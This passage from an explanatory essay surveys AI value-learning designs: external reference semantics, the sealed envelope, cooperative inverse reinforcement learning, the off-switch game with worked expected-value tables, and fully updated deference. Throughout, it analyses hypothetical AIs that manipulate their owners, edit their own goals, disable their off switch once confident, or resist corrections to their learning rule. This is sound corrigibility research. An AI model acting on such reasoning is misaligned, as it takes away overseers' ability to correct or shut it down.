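2. Achieve a particular description, such as fulfilling people's requests without overriding their wishes.
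3. Achieve the thing outside itself that this description approximates.

On the first understanding of Friendliness, the AI can succeed by storing something easier to achieve under that heading. On the second, it has no reason to do that, but it will resist programmers who try to improve the description. On the third, it can accept their improvements and has nothing to gain from editing its own memory, because neither their changes nor its own would alter what Friendliness is.

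The AI learns about Friendliness mainly from what its programmers type. In Yudkowsky's example, it is 90 percent sure that some action is Friendly. It also believes that the programmers would object to only one in 10,000 Friendly actions, but to nine in ten unFriendly ones. Out of 100,000 such cases, they would object to 9 of the 90,000 Friendly actions and 9,000 of the 10,000 unFriendly ones. So if they object, the AI should be 9,000/9,009, or 99.9 percent, sure that the action is unFriendly.

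The AI also has a reason to keep its programmers available. If a plan has a 90 percent chance of fitting the AI's current description of Friendliness, and that description has a 90 percent chance of being right, the plan has only an 81 percent chance of being Friendly. The AI could do better by learning more from its programmers, so it would lose by cutting them off.

This design fixes reference partly by a causal link, as Evans's theory does for names. The AI assumes that the programmers know about Friendliness and that this knowledge causes what they type. But what they type also has other causes, including their prejudices and typing errors, so the AI also needs a description, something like "what the programmers are trying to tell me about". Yudkowsky wanted the AI to examine what caused its programmers' statements, so that it could discount mistakes and follow what the programmers had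 meant.

### The sealed envelope

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a simpler example, in which an AI has the goal "Maximize the realization of the values described in the envelope." The AI doesn't know at first what the envelope contains, but it can form hypotheses and assign them probabilities.

The AI's goal is whatever values the letter in the envelope describes, so a description fixes the reference, as Leverrier's description did for "Neptune". If the goal concerns whatever the envelope contains at the moment, and a thief replaces the letter, the AI should follow the thief's letter. The AI could also write itself a more convenient one. If the goal concerns what the envelope contained when the builders sealed it, replacing the letter doesn't change what the AI should do. The words in the letter, such as "harm", get their reference and any indeterminacy from the language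 the builders wrote in.

*Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group post about Bostrom's book, explains how an AI with such a goal differs from one that pursues rewards. If its owner calls some of its actions "friendly", a reward-seeking AI might try to hear the word as often as possible. A value learner would treat the word as a clue to what it cares about, and tricking the owner into saying it would only make the clue less reliable.

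A commenter on the post doubts that training could produce this difference. Actions in the training data count as friendly because the owner said the word, so "make the owner say it" fits the data perfectly. The reply is that the AI has no reason to force the owner to say the word if it believes that an action's being friendly causes him to say it, rather than the reverse. The training data fit both directions of causation, so this answers the commenter only if developers can give the AI that belief.

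### Learning from what people do

Nobody has a letter that describes human values, so an actual system would have to infer them from other evidence, such as people's behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring a person's goals from her actions. But a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning shouldn't come to want coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore give the robot one permanent objective, to maximize the human's reward. They model this as a game in which the human and the robot receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that the human knows and the robot has to infer.

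In their example, a woman and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1. If she makes two staples, a robot that expects her to choose the most valuable pair will infer only that θ is below 0.5. If it considered all values of θ equally likely beforehand, its average estimate is now 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

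So the objective gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although neither teaching nor learning is part of the objective. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) solves larger games of this kind. In one, the human sometimes waits instead of picking up an ingredient, because picking one up would probably mislead the robot about which recipe she wants. The paper describes the field as still far from solving the problem in the real world.

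The robot's estimate is about the woman's values because they cause her actions and her actions change the estimate. The game doesn't depend on what any word refers to. This causal link is more direct than the one in the envelope case, and a thief can't replace her values as easily as they could replace a letter.

### When it pays to ask

The same approach gives a robot a reason to let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues 2016), a robot considering an act has three options. It can act at once, without consulting the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the act and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

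Suppose the act is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the human knows which it is, she will allow the act when it is good and prevent it when it is bad, so deferring to her has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad.

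Real people make mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the act is good and *q* the probability that the human decides wrongly, whether the act is good or bad. Then acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1) and deferring is worth

10*p*(1 − *q*) − 10(1 − *p*)*q* = 10(*p* − *q*).

| Probability that the act is good | Human's error rate | Act | Stop | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0% | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 5% | 2 | 0 | 5.5 |
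| 0.99 | 0% | 9.8 | 0 | 9.9 |
| 0.99 | 5% | 9.8 | 0 | 9.4 |

In the last row, the robot expects a better outcome if it ignores the human. In general, deferring beats acting only when *p* is less than 1 − *q*, so a robot that expects the human to err 5 percent of the time will stop deferring once it is more than 95 percent sure that the act is good. Sometimes we would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the toddler shouldn't be able to switch the car off.

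Their own model of human error is more forgiving, because it assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The probability that the human allows an act worth *U* is

1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β)),

where a larger β means a less reliable human. Someone who wrongly prevents one in 20 acts worth 10 would wrongly prevent only one in 362 worth 20. But the acts with the largest consequences may also be the hardest to understand, in which case people's mistakes wouldn't become rarer.

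Designers can't solve the problem just by making the robot very uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. More uncertainty than that makes it readier to defer but less useful, and the loss of usefulness is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first communicates her preferences, and the robot uses a machine learning model to estimate how much she values each outcome. As in the original game, the robot never disables its off switch if she is fully rational. If her rationality is limited, it will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. The paper therefore warns against machine learning models that ignore uncertainty. Uncertainty is not always enough, however, since the robot in the last row of the table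 is 1 percent unsure and still ignores the human.

### Fully updated deference

So far, the robot could learn about the act only by seeing whether the human pressed the switch. *Problem of fully updated deference* points out that the robot might do better to learn another way. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this article as a response from Yudkowsky's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to the AI safety group led by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote both Hadfield-Menell papers.

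Suppose the robot disables its switch, studies the human for a year, and can then tell good acts from bad ones with a 1 percent error rate. By the same formula, and ignoring the delay, this plan is worth 10(0.6 − 0.01) = 5.9, while deferring to a human who errs 5 percent of the time is worth 5.5. Once the robot has learned what it can, it has little reason to defer, and if it foresees this, it already has a reason to avoid being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognized this possibility and listed the lack of other sources of information as an important limitation of their model.

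"Problem of fully updated deference" considers two repairs. Designers could make the AI believe that it can't learn its goal by watching people, but then it would have no reason to treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence about its goal. Or they could give it uncertainty that no observation could remove. Once it had gathered all the evidence it could, the AI would average over the remaining possibilities and behave as if it had a fixed goal. For instance, if it couldn't find out whether paperclips or staples were valuable, it might fill half the universe with each, and it would have no reason to let anyone stop it.

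Defenders of these designs can reply that an AI that has learned what people value would be right to stop deferring. In the example, the human herself gets 5.9 instead of 5.5. The reply works if the AI's conclusions are as reliable as its confidence implies, but people want an off switch mainly for cases where an AI is confident and wrong. Suppose the robot is 99 percent sure that each of many acts is good, but only 70 percent of them are. Acting without deferring is then worth 4 per act on average, whereas deferring to a human with a 5 percent error rate would be worth 6.5.

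A more modest defense is that uncertainty helps while an AI is still learning. Developers could let a limited system learn people's values, then inspect the results before giving them to a more powerful system. The inspectors would then be an important part of what ties the AI's objective to people's values, and they might miss a mistake in a complicated model of what people want.

### The rule that connects behavior to values

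An AI can't observe values directly, so it needs a rule for inferring them from what people say and do. The rule is part of the AI, and if it is wrong, more evidence may not help. For example, the woman in the office might strongly prefer staples, with θ at 0.1, but make one of each because she is short of wire for staples. A robot that assumes she always makes what she values most will infer that θ is 0.5 and make 50 of each. These are worth 50 to her, while 90 staples would have been worth 81. If the shortage continues, she will keep making one of each, and the robot will become more confident that θ is 0.5.

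Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested how much such assumptions matter in a simulated navigation task by varying how close to optimal the robot expected the human's behavior to be. The robot did best when it expected behavior somewhere between random and optimal. It learned nothing from watching the human if it expected her to act at random, and if it expected her to act perfectly, it couldn't tell which values were hers because many different values predicted the same path.

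The off switch depends on the same kind of assumption. Suppose the robot is 90 percent sure that an act is good and believes that the human errs 20 percent of the time. It calculates that acting is worth 8 and deferring is worth 7, so it acts. If she actually errs only 1 percent of the time, deferring would have been worth 8.9, given the robot's 90 percent confidence in the act. But her actual reliability doesn't affect the robot's decision unless the robot has some way to learn how reliable she is.

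An AI can also be uncertain about the wrong things. "CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference" describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color. It isn't sure which color that is, so it has a reason to ask. But if it assigns zero probability to people not wanting the paperclips, their protests can't persuade it otherwise.

One reply is that the AI should also treat its rule as uncertain and let people correct it. But it then needs another rule to interpret their corrections. Yudkowsky discusses a version of this problem in which a young AI believes that its programmers' statements are reliable because the programmers told it so. He thinks this circularity does no harm if the statements really are reliable. If the AI tests 100 statements that the programmers called 99 percent certain and finds that only 95 are true, it can start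 treating "99 percent" as 95 percent. But if it catches them in a deliberate lie about something basic, it may come to doubt almost everything they have taught it, including how to detect lies.

An AI may also have a motive to interfere with what it learns. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, notes that the values an agent already has affect how willing it is to learn new ones and how likely it is to manipulate the process. He argues that the problem can be fully solved for agents that assign probabilities to possible utility functions, though he says this design may be too restrictive. Preventing manipulation doesn't ensure that the probabilities are right or that the correct utility function is among the possibilities.

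There may also be no single thing for the AI to learn. The cooperative game assumes that θ is fixed from the start and that the human knows it, but people change their minds, and some of their preferences may depend on what the AI shows them. If nothing in a person corresponds to θ, the AI will still arrive at an estimate and act on it, even though θ would refer to nothing, like Priestley's term "phlogiston".

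### What each design leaves to the agent

All four designs place part of the objective beyond the AI's control and leave another part to the AI's own model.

| Design | Outside the AI | In the AI's own model |
|---|---|---|
| External reference semantics | What Friendliness is, and what the programmers know about it | How strongly their statements count as evidence |
| Sealed envelope | The original letter, and what its words refer to | Which letter counts, and what it probably says |
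| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | The human's values and actions | Which values are possible, and how values lead to actions |
| Off-switch game | Whether the act is good for the human, and what she decides | How likely the act is to be good, and how often she errs |

The AI acts on what is in the last column, but its success depends on what is in the middle column. These designs connect the two more closely than a fixed description does, because the AI has a reason to improve its model. This works only if developers can give the AI this kind of objective. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* calls learning people's values the easy step, because even a permanently misaligned agent would try to learn them for its own purposes.

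Yudkowsky warned in 2001 that a system could have all the mechanisms for uncertain goals and still lack external reference. He wrote that unless its designers define it very carefully, its goals will probably be proxies for whatever events adjust them. An AI that raises its estimate of Friendliness whenever someone types "good" may be tracking actual Friendliness or only the typing. As with the coin and the right-hand end of the level, its behavior can look the same in either case until the typing no longer matches actual Friendliness.

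People can reduce the AI's share by keeping the power to change its rule for learning values. But "Problem of fully updated deference" argues that the AI would by default resist such a change, just as it would resist a change to a fixed goal, because it expects adopting a different rule to lead to a worse outcome as judged by its present one. An engineer who discovers that the office has run out of staple wire would therefore have to correct the robot's rule while it still can't stop her.
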